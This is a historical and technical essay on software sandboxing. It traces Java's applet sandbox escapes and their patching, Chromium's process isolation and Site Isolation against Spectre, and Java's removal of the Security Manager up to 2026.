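
In late August, researchers found criminals using a new attack against Java 7. Gowdiak (2012) recognised two of the flaws it exploited as ones he had reported in April. Five days before he wrote, Oracle had told him that it had fixed both in its development code and would release the fixes in a future update. Oracle then issued an emergency patch.

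| Oracle's update | What it fixed | What remained or soon appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2012, emergency | Four reported flaws and part of a fifth | A flaw reported the next day made a full escape possible again |
| 16 October 2012, scheduled | 19 reported flaws | A flaw from September that allowed a full bypass in every version tested, back to Java 1.4 |
| January 2013, emergency | Part of another attack already in use | One underlying bug, and two new flaws reported on 18 January |
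| 1 February 2013, scheduled | Four reported flaws, including the one from September | One of the flaws from January |
| 4 March 2013, emergency | A flaw that others had reported | Eight flaws that Security Explorations had reported |
| 16 April 2013, scheduled | Most of those eight | Another reflection flaw, reported on 22 April |

The log is one side's account, and the two sides disagreed about some entries. Oracle eventually closed two of the eight flaws still open in March, saying Java's specification allowed the behaviour. It said the September flaw had to wait because the October update was in final testing with other products, and a delay would have held back 139 other fixes. Security Explorations replied with a fix that changed 25 characters of source code and took less than half an hour to write. It argued that the fix needed no such testing. Gowdiak later said Oracle's own patch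 mirrored this fix.

The January attack exploited a library class that loaded other classes for any caller. Gowdiak (2013) wrote that the bug Oracle had left in place prompted his firm to look for others, and the firm found two more that together gave a full sandbox escape. In April, a year after the first reports, Gowdiak was surprised to find what he called one of the simplest and most powerful reflection flaws. He suspected that Oracle had looked for dangerous reflection calls mainly in the classes that applets could use, and had missed one elsewhere.

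In 2013 attackers used Java as their main way into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter, according to Gowdiak, and the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable it. He also cited Cisco's annual security report, which found that Java accounted for 91 per cent of the signs of compromise it recorded that year.

Between December 2012 and January 2014, Oracle added increasingly strict warnings that appeared before Java ran an applet, and treated unsigned code as a security risk. Users now had to decide whether to trust an applet's author, although Sun had built the sandbox so that they could run applets without making that decision.

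### How patches left the causes in place

All of these bypasses came from a kind of mistake that was already known. Gowdiak, the founder of Security Explorations, had reported more than 20 flaws to Sun in 2005, many involving reflection. By 2010 Java's own secure coding guidelines warned programmers about methods that skip checks depending on their immediate caller. Java 7 nevertheless added many more such methods. An Oracle vice-president said in September 2013 that most of the problems dated from Java 1.4 and earlier. Gowdiak answered that nearly all the flaws he had reported in 2012 and 2013 were in classes that Java 7 had added or changed. Both could be partly right, since programmers were repeating an old mistake in new code.

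Oracle also kept extending the list of restricted packages. Not counting subpackages, the list had four packages in the first release of Java 7, eight in an early 2013 update, and 47 in a Java 8 release from 2016. Each addition made some dangerous classes harder to reach, but it also meant the maintainers had to keep library routines from leaking references to one more package. Holzinger and colleagues called the growth a dangerous trend. They would have preferred proper permission checks on the sensitive functions themselves, so that a leaked reference would be harmless.

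Several patches blocked the demonstration that came with a report but did not fix the underlying flaw. In July 2013 Security Explorations reported a type confusion flaw in method handles, and Oracle patched it that October. In March 2016 Gowdiak showed that changing four characters in his original program defeated the patch, and Oracle issued another emergency update that month. IBM incorrectly patched four of the flaws he had reported in its version of Java, one of them twice. By then, as Holzinger and colleagues noted, almost none of the sandbox's original designers were still in charge of it, and the vendors no longer seemed to understand how its parts were meant to work together.

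Oracle's engineers did address one of the deeper causes. The runtime had relied on a hand-maintained list of caller-sensitive methods to identify the right caller for reflection and method handles. In *JEP 176*, Rose, Thalinger and Chung (2013) proposed replacing this approach, which they acknowledged was "brittle and difficult to maintain". From Java 8 on, each caller-sensitive method carried a label that the runtime could check. Haley (2013), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, welcomed the change on OpenJDK's mailing list but noted that it "doesn't solve the whole problem", because code could still find its caller in other ways. The label made it easier to identify the caller correctly, but the methods still handled a request based on that one caller.

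### Whether the design was repairable

The exploit study can be read as a defence of stack inspection. If most attacks bypassed the stack walk, Java's maintainers might have saved the sandbox by closing those bypasses. Holzinger and colleagues estimated that changing a handful of caller-sensitive methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits.

The 2017 follow-up tried a version of this on OpenJDK 8. The researchers found 86 library methods that looked up their callers, and 35 of those used the result to skip a permission check. They removed the shortcut from 32 and deleted one method that nothing in the library used. They left the other two alone because the permission check itself depended on them, so adding checks there created a circle of checks that stopped Java from starting. A tool then wrapped 1,399 library calls in `doPrivileged`, so that existing programs would keep working and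 every elevation of privilege would be visible in the code.

Speed had been one reason for the shortcuts, and it no longer seemed a good one. With a Security Manager active, the average time for individual methods rose from 3.8 microseconds to 6.2. But in tests with twelve real applications, the altered Java was never more than about 1 per cent slower than the original. The slowdown was small because a `doPrivileged` call ends the stack walk early, much as a shortcut avoids it.

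The security benefit is harder to judge. The tool could not distinguish legitimate library calls from faulty ones, so where a confused deputy called a shortcut method directly, the tool wrapped that call too and preserved the flaw. Attacks that reached such methods through reflection failed, however. Holzinger and colleagues examined 48 exploits from Security Explorations, found at least four that depended on the shortcuts, and confirmed that their version blocked them. That is far fewer than 22 in 61, partly because many exploits abused a different kind of caller-sensitive method, which chooses a class loader according to its caller and was outside the scope of the change. The main gain would have come later, because a careless wrapper added to the altered library would no longer have given away a privilege.

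The change also caused problems for administrators. Some programs had relied on shortcuts for access that their policy files didn't list, and now needed explicit permissions. Java's permissions for reflection were all or nothing, so a program that needed to inspect its own classes would have gained the right to inspect all classes. Oracle's security team was considering the proposal when the paper appeared, four years before OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager.

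In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), Coker, Maass and colleagues approached repair by asking how much of the sandbox's flexibility legitimate programs used. They studied 36 open-source applications that interacted with the Security Manager and found that developers regularly misunderstood it. Some installed managers that could be removed by the code they were meant to restrict. Others used the Security Manager for purposes that had little to do with security, such as preventing a component from shutting down the whole program. Exploits weakened a strict manager once it was in place or obtained classes with more privileges than their own, which legitimate applications hardly ever did.

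From this, the researchers derived two rules. The first is that once an application has installed a security manager that sandboxed code may not replace, nothing may change that manager. The second is that code may not load classes more privileged than itself. Enforcing these rules at runtime stopped all ten Java 7 exploits in their test without breaking the benign applications they tried.

This is the stronger evidence that the sandbox could be repaired, because the rules did not require anyone to find each flaw first. Much of the flexibility that made Java's sandbox so hard to secure served almost nobody, and a stricter design could have left it out. But the people who wrote the ten exploits did not know about the rules, so they had no reason to avoid breaking them. An attacker who did know might have found a way to use stolen privileges while leaving the security manager in place.

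Holzinger and colleagues thought other parts of the problem would be harder to fix. They saw no systematic remedy for the 28 exploits that needed only one flaw, because the flaws were so varied. They thought securing class loading fully would take a major redesign, and fixing reflection would break existing programs. OpenJDK later accepted breaking some programs to protect the platform's integrity. Its changes, listed in a draft by Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), include closing most of Java's internal classes to outside code and deprecating the memory functions of `Unsafe`.

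So the maintainers could probably have made bypasses much rarer, but they could not easily have made the remaining ones less useful to attackers, because the monitor would still have shared a process with the code it restricted. Google had to decide how much to rely on such a sandbox after Security Explorations reported more than 40 flaws in App Engine, a service that ran customers' Java programs on Google's servers. According to Gowdiak, Google concluded that it was best to treat the Java runtime as already compromised and concentrate on building another layer of sandbox around it.

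## 2008 to 2026: Browsers put untrusted pages in separate processes

Google built Chrome on the assumption it later made about Java, that attackers would eventually take over the code that handled untrusted input. It released the browser in 2008, along with Chromium, the open-source project underlying it. Most browsers at the time ran as a single process with all the user's rights, so an attacker who exploited one bug in the code for displaying images could read the user's files or install a program. Internet Explorer 7's "protected mode" on Windows Vista stopped the browser from writing to the user's files, but an attacker could still read them and send them elsewhere.

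### A renderer that may already be compromised

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes a browser with two main parts. The rendering engine, or renderer, parses a web page, decodes its images, runs its JavaScript and draws the result. The browser kernel, which is separate from the operating system's kernel, manages windows, downloads, saved passwords, network access and cookies (small records that let a site recognise a logged-in user). It has the user's full rights and acts as a broker for the renderers. Each renderer is a separate process with very few rights, and Chromium originally started roughly one per tab.

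The design assumes an attacker who owns a web address, can get people to visit it, and knows an unpatched flaw that lets the attacker run any code inside the browser. Barth and colleagues put the cost of the address at about $5, and had once attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. They wanted to prevent such an attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed in other programs, or reading files on the disk.

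The browser kernel treats the renderer as a black box that takes in web pages and produces bitmaps. It enforces only coarse rules. For example, any renderer may request an ordinary web address, but most may not request one that begins with `file:`, which refers to the user's own disk. Java's designers had given each class its own permissions, whereas Chromium's first version treated the entire web as a single party.

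Coarse rules kept the browser kernel's checks simpler and websites working. Earlier research browsers had isolated sites, or even individual pages, from one another, but many existing sites did not work properly in them. Chromium passed 99 per cent of 10,115 compatibility tests.

This division of labour puts the riskiest work in the renderer, where an attack can do the least harm. For example, when a site supplies a small icon to show beside its name, the browser kernel downloads the file and passes it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain bitmap. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder therefore gains control of a renderer, not the browser kernel.

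The renderer had about a million lines of code and the browser kernel about 700,000, far too many for anyone to verify as Anderson had required in 1972. But after the split, the trusted computing base for the user's files no longer included the code that attackers could most easily reach.

### One file upload

Uploading a file shows how the broker works. Suppose a user wants to attach a photograph to a message on a webmail site.

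1. The user clicks the site's upload button. The operating system delivers the click to the browser kernel, which forwards it to the renderer because the user clicked inside the page.
2. The renderer asks for a file. It cannot open one or list the user's folders itself.
3. The browser kernel shows a file picker, and the user chooses `holiday.jpg`.
4. The browser kernel records that this renderer may upload `holiday.jpg`.
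5. The renderer asks to upload the file, and the browser kernel checks the request against its record and allows it.

A renderer that an attacker has taken over can request `tax-return.pdf` instead, but the browser kernel refuses because the user never chose that file for that renderer. Java's faulty font library also opened files for less trusted code, but it accepted the file name from that code. In the browser, the user chooses the file, and that choice both identifies the file and grants access to it, much as Hardy's capabilities would, so no separate permission step is needed.

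The rule is still coarse. It gives the permission to the renderer rather than to the webmail site, so a compromised renderer could send the photograph to any server. The permission also lasts until the renderer closes.

### How Windows and Linux enforce the limits

Putting a renderer in a separate process protects the user's files only if the renderer can't open them itself. On Windows, every process carries a security token that lists the accounts and groups it acts for, and Windows checks the token when the process tries to open a protected object such as a file. Before a Chromium renderer handles any web content, it alters its own token so that Windows can use the listed accounts to deny access but not to grant it, which makes almost every check fail.

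Chromium also runs the renderer on a separate, invisible desktop, because some Windows functions let one program monitor or control others on the same desktop with little checking. It places the renderer in a job object, a Windows mechanism that restricts the renderer's ability to start new processes or use the clipboard.

The first version had gaps where Windows did not check the token. Many USB sticks used FAT32, an old file system that cannot store access rules, so a compromised renderer could read and change everything on them. Windows also granted access to any object that had no access list, and a few third-party programs created such objects.

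Chromium's 2008 sandbox worked only on Windows, but the same approach carries over to other operating systems. *The Limits Of Sandboxing And Next Steps* (Palmer, 2021), by a member of Google's Chrome security team, describes the process boundary as the fundamental building block, along with system-call filters and identities with few privileges. On Linux, a process can use a filter called seccomp to give the kernel rules about which system calls it may make. The kernel applies these rules to every later call, and the process cannot remove them, even if an attacker takes it over. Chrome on Linux also gives its renderers their own view of the system, without the user's files or a network connection.

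### What the 2008 evaluation counted

Barth and colleagues estimated what their design would achieve by looking at every vulnerability patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008. For each one, they asked which part of Chromium would have contained the same mistake.

| Where the flaw would have been | All vulnerabilities | Those that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
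| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

On this count, the sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or about 70 per cent. Another 8 were in the browser kernel, where the browser did not properly check values it passed to the operating system. In one, it passed a badly formed web address to the Windows function that launches other programs. Barth and colleagues thought that more sandboxing would not have stopped these flaws, because the browser must eventually make such calls.

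Chromium's own designers forecast these figures from other browsers' bugs. They counted a flaw as contained if it would have left the attacker inside a renderer, which ignores attackers who have a second flaw to get out. The figures also depend on how each company reports its bugs, and one entry for Firefox could stand for 20 or 30 separate mistakes.

A flaw in Chromium itself gave a more direct test. After building the sandbox, but before the first public release, the team learned that the browser's parser for XML, a text format for structured data, was open to a known attack. A malicious document could make the parser insert the contents of another file, such as the system's password file. The renderer passed the request to the browser kernel, which refused it because it was for a `file:` address. But when the document named a page on another website, the browser kernel fetched the page,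 and the attacker could read it.

### What the first design left open

The XML attack worked against other websites because Barth and colleagues had left theft between sites out of scope. A browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one site reading another site's data. In the first Chromium, only the renderer enforced this policy. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore obtain every site's cookies and the passwords saved in the browser, act as the user at their bank, and reach web servers behind a company's firewall. The design also offered no extra protection against phishing, in which a dishonest site imitates an honest one, or against flaws in websites themselves.

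For someone who keeps their mail, photographs and money online, these are serious omissions. The sandbox protected the computer but not the user's accounts.

Plug-ins, separately installed programs such as Adobe's Flash Player that displayed content the browser couldn't, were a second large hole. Chromium ran each plug-in in its own process, but outside the sandbox and with the user's full rights, because existing plug-ins had been written on the assumption that they could write files or use the microphone. Java applets also ran through a plug-in, so Chrome's sandbox did not confine an applet that had escaped Java's. The Java attacks of 2012 and 2013 are therefore little evidence of how well Chromium confined its renderers.

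### Why Spectre defeats secrecy within a process

Until 2018, an attacker who controlled one site generally needed a browser bug to read another site's data. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers made public that January, did not need one.

Processors are much faster than main memory, so they don't wait for every value to arrive. If a program's next step depends on a comparison that is not yet finished, the processor guesses the result and continues. It discards the work if the guess was wrong. Consider a script containing these lines:

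```
if index < length of list:
    value = list[index]
    read table[value × 4096]
```

The script first runs them many times with a valid index, so the processor begins to predict that the comparison will succeed. Then it supplies an index far beyond the end of the list. Before the comparison finishes, the processor proceeds as if it had succeeded, reads a byte that the script isn't allowed to read, and uses that byte to choose an entry in the table. A moment later the comparison fails, and the processor discards both values.

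However, the discarded read of the table had already copied one entry into the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can reach quickly. The script now times a read of each entry. Whichever entry is fastest to read reveals the byte, and by repeating these steps the script can read other parts of the process's memory.

A Spectre attack stays within the rules of the language. The bounds check is present and gives the right answer, and the script never receives the forbidden value. Even a runtime and checker with no bugs would leak, because Spectre exploits processor behavior that language definitions don't cover. The attack only reads memory, so it could not have switched off Java's Security Manager by changing a private field. But a language-level sandbox cannot be relied on to keep secrets from hostile code in the same process.

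*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares three responses. Browser makers first made clocks less precise, rounding times to 20 microseconds or a millisecond, and disabled a feature that scripts could use to build a more precise one. But scripts can measure time in many other ways, and an attacker can amplify a small delay until it is long enough to measure with a coarse clock. The change also hurt legitimate programs that needed exact timing.

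The second response was to change the compiler so that JavaScript code could not read forbidden data even during a wrong guess. New variants kept appearing, and one was especially hard for a compiler to block. The protections also slowed some programs by up to 15 per cent. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

The third response was to assume that a script can read everything in its own process, and to keep other sites' secrets out of that process.

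### Site Isolation

Google had been working for years before Spectre to keep different sites in separate processes, as a defence against compromised renderers. By the time of Spectre, Edge, Safari and Firefox also ran pages in sandboxed processes, but all the major browsers, including Chrome, could still put several sites in the same process. Site Isolation, which Google turned on for Chrome's desktop users in mid-2018, dedicates each renderer to a single site.

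A site here means a protocol and a registered domain name, so `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Separating each address would have been stricter, but it could have broken up to 13.4 per cent of page loads, because those pages used an old feature to share data across a domain.

Most of the difficulty came from pages that contain other pages. A news article may include an advertisement from one company and a video from another, each in its own frame. Chrome now draws these frames in different processes and combines the pictures. Features such as finding a word used to search the whole page in one process. They now have to collect results from several processes without revealing to one site what the others contain.

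Separate processes don't fully protect a site's data, because pages can legitimately load files from other sites. A hostile page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display it, but the data would already be in the hostile page's memory, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore inspects certain types of file before they reach the renderer and blocks those that seem to contain another site's data. The filter lets unclear cases through, because many servers label their files wrongly.

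The broker also had to start recording which site each renderer belongs to and refusing its requests for any other site's cookies or saved passwords. An uncompromised renderer would not make such a request, so Chrome can treat the request as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

Reis and colleagues measured the overhead by comparing two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018. The typical number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 per cent, a smaller increase than in the number of renderers, because each one did less work. The time before a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25 per cent. Going back to a recently visited page took 28 per cent longer on the faster loads, a delay of only 50 milliseconds.

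The project took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed almost 450,000 lines of code, over a quarter of the size of the 2008 browser. This work allowed Chrome to remove the compiler protections and restore precise clocks.

Site Isolation seems to have reduced data theft between sites. Between 2014 and 2018, people reported 94 bugs in Chrome that let one site read another's pages, and Site Isolation prevents such attacks for the data it isolates. Chrome received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before Site Isolation's release and two in the six months after. Site Isolation made both of the later bugs harmless on desktops. These are small numbers over a short period, and researchers may have started looking for other kinds of bug.

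The design did not protect images or scripts loaded from other sites, and phones at first lacked the memory for it. It also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. Some attacks related to Spectre can read memory belonging to other processes or the kernel, and browsers need separate fixes for those.

### Whether the boundary has held

Google's threat intelligence group counts zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of these, a historic low and far below their share in 2021 and 2022. The group takes this as a sign that efforts to strengthen browsers are working.

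A low count does not show what happened once an attacker controlled a renderer. The best evidence on that is the review's account of sandbox escapes found in 2025. According to Charrier and colleagues, all of them exploited components of a particular operating system or device, and none was a general attack on the browser's sandbox, unlike some in 2021 and 2023.

| Escape | How the attacker left the renderer | Where the mistake was |
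|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | Sent a special value through Chrome's messaging system and received a reference to a Windows object that it should not have had | Handling of Windows references in messages between processes |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Sent Android a notification containing a Java object that should not exist | Android's runtime |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Sent a sequence of graphics commands | Qualcomm's graphics library |
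| CVE-2025-6558 | Sent graphics commands in an order that the browser should have rejected | Missing check, which Google added to Chrome's graphics layer |
| CVE-2025-14174 | Caused Chrome to give the wrong size for an area of memory | Chrome's graphics layer on Apple devices |

The table supports a weaker claim than the review makes. Each attack worked only on certain systems, but at least two involved mistakes in ANGLE, the Chrome graphics layer that translates a page's drawing commands into a form the device can use. The first escape also passed through Chrome's messaging system. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), a series from the browser's security team, includes a mid-2025 report that the team had fixed "structural weaknesses" in how this system passes references, after a bug in the previous quarter. In that attack, the broker became a confused deputy, much like the trusted library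 code that handed out a reference to a restricted class in the Java exploits.

So attackers usually got out through services that a renderer is allowed to use, rather than by defeating the kernel's basic separation of processes. Graphics is the most exposed of these services because websites choose the commands, and the process that carries them out has more rights than a renderer. *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) explains that attackers often combine a flaw in the renderer with one in the graphics process and sometimes a third in the operating system's kernel. Two of the 2025 graphics escapes were part of chains of three flaws.

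Attackers still exploit flaws in Chrome. On 3 September, Google patched its sixth Chrome zero-day of 2026, a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*). Markovic (2026) reported another less than a week later in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*. The total had reached eight by 10 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). Chrome alone therefore had about as many in just over ten months as the review's share implies for all browsers in 2025, although the two counts may classify flaws differently.

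The November flaw was in Chrome's XML code, like the one the team found in 2008. According to Google's description, quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026), it let an attacker run code "inside the sandbox". The flaw alone would not have given the attacker access to the user's files. Chrome's count of zero-days therefore measures how often attackers gained a foothold, and only some of the flaws counted let them escape the sandbox.

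The true number of browser attacks is unknown. Charrier and colleagues warn that attackers have become better at hiding, so fewer attacks may have been detected. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies target a few chosen people and have a strong reason to keep a working exploit chain secret. The published record is therefore stronger evidence that mass attacks through Chrome are rare than that Chrome keeps out well-funded attackers.

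With those qualifications, the boundary has largely held. Some attackers can still compromise a browser, but taking over a renderer has usually not been enough to take over the computer, whereas many of the Java exploits needed only one flaw.

### Other explanations for the better record

Chrome also differs from Java in how quickly users get fixes. It normally updates itself, though Arntz notes that a user who never closes the browser can fall behind. Urgent patches also come out quickly. The November 2026 flaw was reported on the 6th, and a patch was available by the 10th. The Java flaw that Security Explorations reported in September 2012 was not fixed until February 2013. Fast updates cannot stop the first use of a zero-day, but they give criminals less time to copy it and use it on other people.

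Google also searches for bugs by paying outside researchers who report them and relying heavily on fuzzing, in which a program feeds the browser huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that crash it. The December 2026 update fixed 229 security flaws, 21 of them critical, and one in September fixed 230. Those totals reflect both how many flaws the code still contains and how thoroughly people, and now AI models, are searching it.

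Browsers became safer partly because they stopped running plug-ins, including Java, which makes the comparison with Java less clean. Reis and colleagues name Java applets and Flash among the most exploitable parts of older browsers, and link their disappearance to the growth of attacks on the renderer. Attackers have also found easier targets elsewhere, and 48 per cent of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count were in business software and equipment.

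No experiment has separated the effects of these causes, but some evidence points specifically to isolation. Most of Chrome is written in C++, which lacks Java's memory safety, so its better record did not come from code that was inherently harder to exploit. Updates and fuzzing can make usable flaws rarer, but process separation is the reason an attacker who already has one needs another.

A case from Samsung phones shows what can happen without process isolation. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images uploaded between July 2024 and February 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The file names suggest that the images had arrived over WhatsApp. A Samsung service automatically scanned images on the phone using a C++ library, and decoded them in a process that could access all the user's pictures and videos. One flaw in the library was enough to give the attackers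 the same access. Chromium had been sending even site icons to a sandboxed process for decoding since 2008. The Samsung library also lacked several other protections against memory bugs, but with isolation the attackers would have needed a second flaw.

Most likely, the causes reinforced each other. Isolation means attackers need several unpatched flaws at once, which gets harder the faster Google finds and fixes them.

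### The Rule of 2 and the limits of sandboxing

Chromium's developers have condensed much of this experience into a rule for new code. Ade (2019), in *The Chromium Chronicle #5*, gives it as "no more than two of unsafe data, unsafe code, and unsafe process". Unsafe data comes from a source that the browser has no reason to trust. Unsafe code is written in a language without memory safety, such as C++. An unsafe process has high privileges. Applied to a few tasks, the rule works like this:

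| Task | Untrusted data | Memory-unsafe language | Privileged process | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A renderer decodes a page's image in C++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The browser's main process decodes the image in Rust, a memory-safe language | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The main process reads its own built-in settings in C++ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The main process decodes a page's image in C++ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

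The Samsung service broke this rule. In the second row, memory safety protects Chrome's own code from hostile data, and the attacker doesn't write the Rust code. This differs from the approach that failed in Java, where the sandbox used memory safety to confine hostile programs.

Ade also tells developers to assume that every process except the main one is already compromised, and to check each message from those processes. If a renderer claims to represent a particular site, the main process should check the claim against its own records.

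Chrome has not always met this standard. For years the code that handled network traffic ran in the main process, which led to some critical vulnerabilities. By 2019 that code had its own process on some platforms, and a sandbox was planned. In early 2026, Chromium's security team was still experimenting with a sandbox for it on Windows.

In 2020 Google reported that around 70 per cent of Chrome's serious security bugs were memory-safety mistakes, based on 912 bugs since 2015. Chromium's *Memory safety*, which presents the analysis, warns that "we are reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation". The network process, for example, reads complicated data from anyone on the internet and handles information for many sites at once. Its developers could give each site its own network process, as they did with renderers, but Chrome would then need far more processes. Processes use memory,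 and on Android, starting too many makes the phone shut down other apps and tabs. Some Chrome features had already failed to ship because a new process for untrusted data would have used too many resources.

Google (2021) repeated the warning. It still described sandboxing, site isolation and fuzzing as Chrome's main defences, but said it could no longer rely on them alone to stop real attacks. Google decided to put more effort into removing bugs at their source.

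Since then they have replaced the code that reads PNG images and JSON data with memory-safe versions, and begun moving some of the main process's security checks to Rust. They are also preparing to move ANGLE into the renderer's sandbox, so that an attacker who exploits it would gain much less. They have added another barrier inside the renderer, the V8 sandbox, which is meant to stop a bug in the JavaScript engine from corrupting the rest of the process's memory. Like Java's check, the V8 sandbox works within a single process, but if it fails, the operating system still confines that process.

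Palmer considered good sandboxing "extremely necessary" but not sufficient for Chromium, which he thought was close to the practical limit of how much it could sandbox. He told developers of other software that they might still have plenty of room to sandbox more.

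## 2003 to 2026: Which language-level sandboxes were withdrawn and which remain

Java's maintainers withdrew the sandbox instead of attempting the redesign that researchers had called for. They did so in steps over eight years to give old programs time to adapt.

### How Java lost its sandbox

Applets were withdrawn first. Browser makers were already dropping support for them when Java 9 deprecated the Applet API, the classes developers used to build applets (Race, 2024, *JEP 504*).

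| Release | Year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Java 9 | 2017 | Deprecates the Applet API |
| Oracle's Java 11 | 2018 | Drops the browser plug-in that ran applets |
| Java 17 | 2021 | Deprecates the Security Manager and prints a warning when a program uses it |
| Java 18 | 2022 | Stops programs from installing a Security Manager while running, unless the user has allowed it |
| Java 24 | 2025 | Disables the Security Manager permanently |
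| Java 25 | 2025 | Deprecates seven of the permission classes |
| Java 26 | 2026 | Removes the Applet API |

Java 24 reports an error and exits if a user tries to start it with a Security Manager. The method that looks up the current manager always returns null, which is the state most of the old exploits were meant to produce. `doPrivileged` just runs the action it receives. A few programs called the permission checker directly to enforce their own rules, and that check now always fails. Mullan and Buckley rejected a check that always succeeds, because those programs would then have run unprotected without their maintainers knowing. The change deleted over 50,000 lines, including tests. According to OpenJDK's *Integrated*, a notice of the finished change, the deletions included the virtual machine's code for the privileged stack walk.

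The Security Manager API remains in a non-functional form so that old libraries still work. Oracle promises in *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* to remove it in a future release. Java 27 came out on 15 September 2026, and the API's removal is not among the nine main features described in HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)*. The `AllPermission` class may outlast the other permission classes. Mullan exempted it in *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* because the WildFly application server uses it for its own purposes.

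The sandbox also still works on computers that run older versions of Java. Oracle's updates to Java 8 still support applets for what Race (2025) calls "increasingly rare legacy browser situations" in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*.

### Insecure or unused

The case for removing the Security Manager was that it protected too little and that hardly anyone used it. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. OpenJDK could name only a handful of applications and frameworks that shipped with policy files. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most programs that turned the Security Manager on gave their own code every permission. They also saw almost no discussion of the warnings that Java 17 started printing. Kafka, a widely used system for passing data between programs, officially supported the Security Manager but had no tests of that support, according to Apache Kafka's *KIP-1006*.

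OpenJDK blamed the permission model, which offered no partial protection. A developer might only want to stop a program from reading files outside one directory, but turning on the Security Manager also blocked the program's network connections, file writes and other sensitive operations until the developer found and listed a permission for each. The policy language could not allow everything except reading certain files.

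Libraries made this harder because the stack walk checked every caller, so an application had to hold all the permissions its libraries needed unless those libraries used `doPrivileged` carefully. Many developers gave up and granted all permissions. OpenJDK also said the checks often made programs unacceptably slow.

Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), a personal view from a member of the Java team, traces these problems to stack inspection. A simpler sandbox, such as a container (a group of processes with a restricted view of the system), applies the same rules to the whole program. Java's rules varied with the code on the stack, so the correct policy depended on the internal workings of the application and all its libraries, and any update could change it. As programs increasingly passed work between threads, the stack also became a poor record of which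 code had requested an operation. Developers had to save and restore the security context by hand at each handover.

Meanwhile, the maintainers had to support the feature whether or not anyone turned it on. Over 1,000 methods had to check for permission, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. Even getting the local time required raised privileges, because the library reads an internal time-zone file that its caller might not be allowed to open. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods and kept about 4,000 tests.

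The claim that the Security Manager protected too little rests on weaker evidence. OpenJDK said the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list, and could not stop attacks like Spectre. But the 19 include mistakes such as failing to check input, which containers don't prevent either. Containers and the Security Manager are both meant to limit what happens after such a mistake. The record of escapes up to 2013 is better evidence that the Security Manager was insecure, but OpenJDK did not base its argument on that record.

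Sandbox escapes probably hastened the end of applets, but they don't explain why so few servers used the Security Manager. Its withdrawal shows that a sandbox can fail because its rules are too hard to write, even where nobody attacks it. The withdrawal therefore doesn't settle whether language-level sandboxes can be secure.

### Restricting one library inside a program

Containers cannot replace everything that Java lost. A modern program typically includes dozens of libraries by strangers, and the kernel cannot tell them apart.

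In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone conceded that serialization and XML parsers had broken Java's original sandbox, but he objected to removing the Security Manager because it could still limit the damage from a flawed library in a trusted program. An attacker who exploited the flaw would get only the permissions of the code involved, whereas without the Security Manager the attacker could load new code and do anything the process could do.

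Firmstone also thought the practical problems were solvable. He offered a tool that runs a program, records each permission it uses and writes a policy file. The developer reviews the file and removes anything suspicious, such as a connection to an unknown server. He blamed the slowness on Java's built-in policy code and offered a faster replacement. However, the tool records only the permissions used during the test, so a rarely used feature may fail later. Firmstone also recommended a separate policy for each Java release. Generating these policies takes less work than writing them by hand, but it leaves much of the upkeep that OpenJDK had complained about.

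Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, valued these restrictions enough to rebuild them. Elasticsearch had run with the Security Manager on by default, partly because users could supply scripts, as Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager* explains. Elastic's 2019 slides, *Elasticsearch - Securing software while maintaining usability*, warned that the Security Manager could fail. Elasticsearch therefore also had the operating system, through seccomp on Linux, block any later attempt to start another process.

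Elasticsearch replaced the Security Manager with a system called entitlements. When Elasticsearch starts, it attaches a component to its own Java runtime that adds a check to sensitive library methods, according to a reply in the forum thread *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*. Elasticsearch has needed this since version 8.19, which runs on Java 24. According to Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*, each module (a named group of Java packages) receives rights such as making outgoing connections or reading a particular file, and anyone installing a plug-in that requests extra rights sees a large warning.

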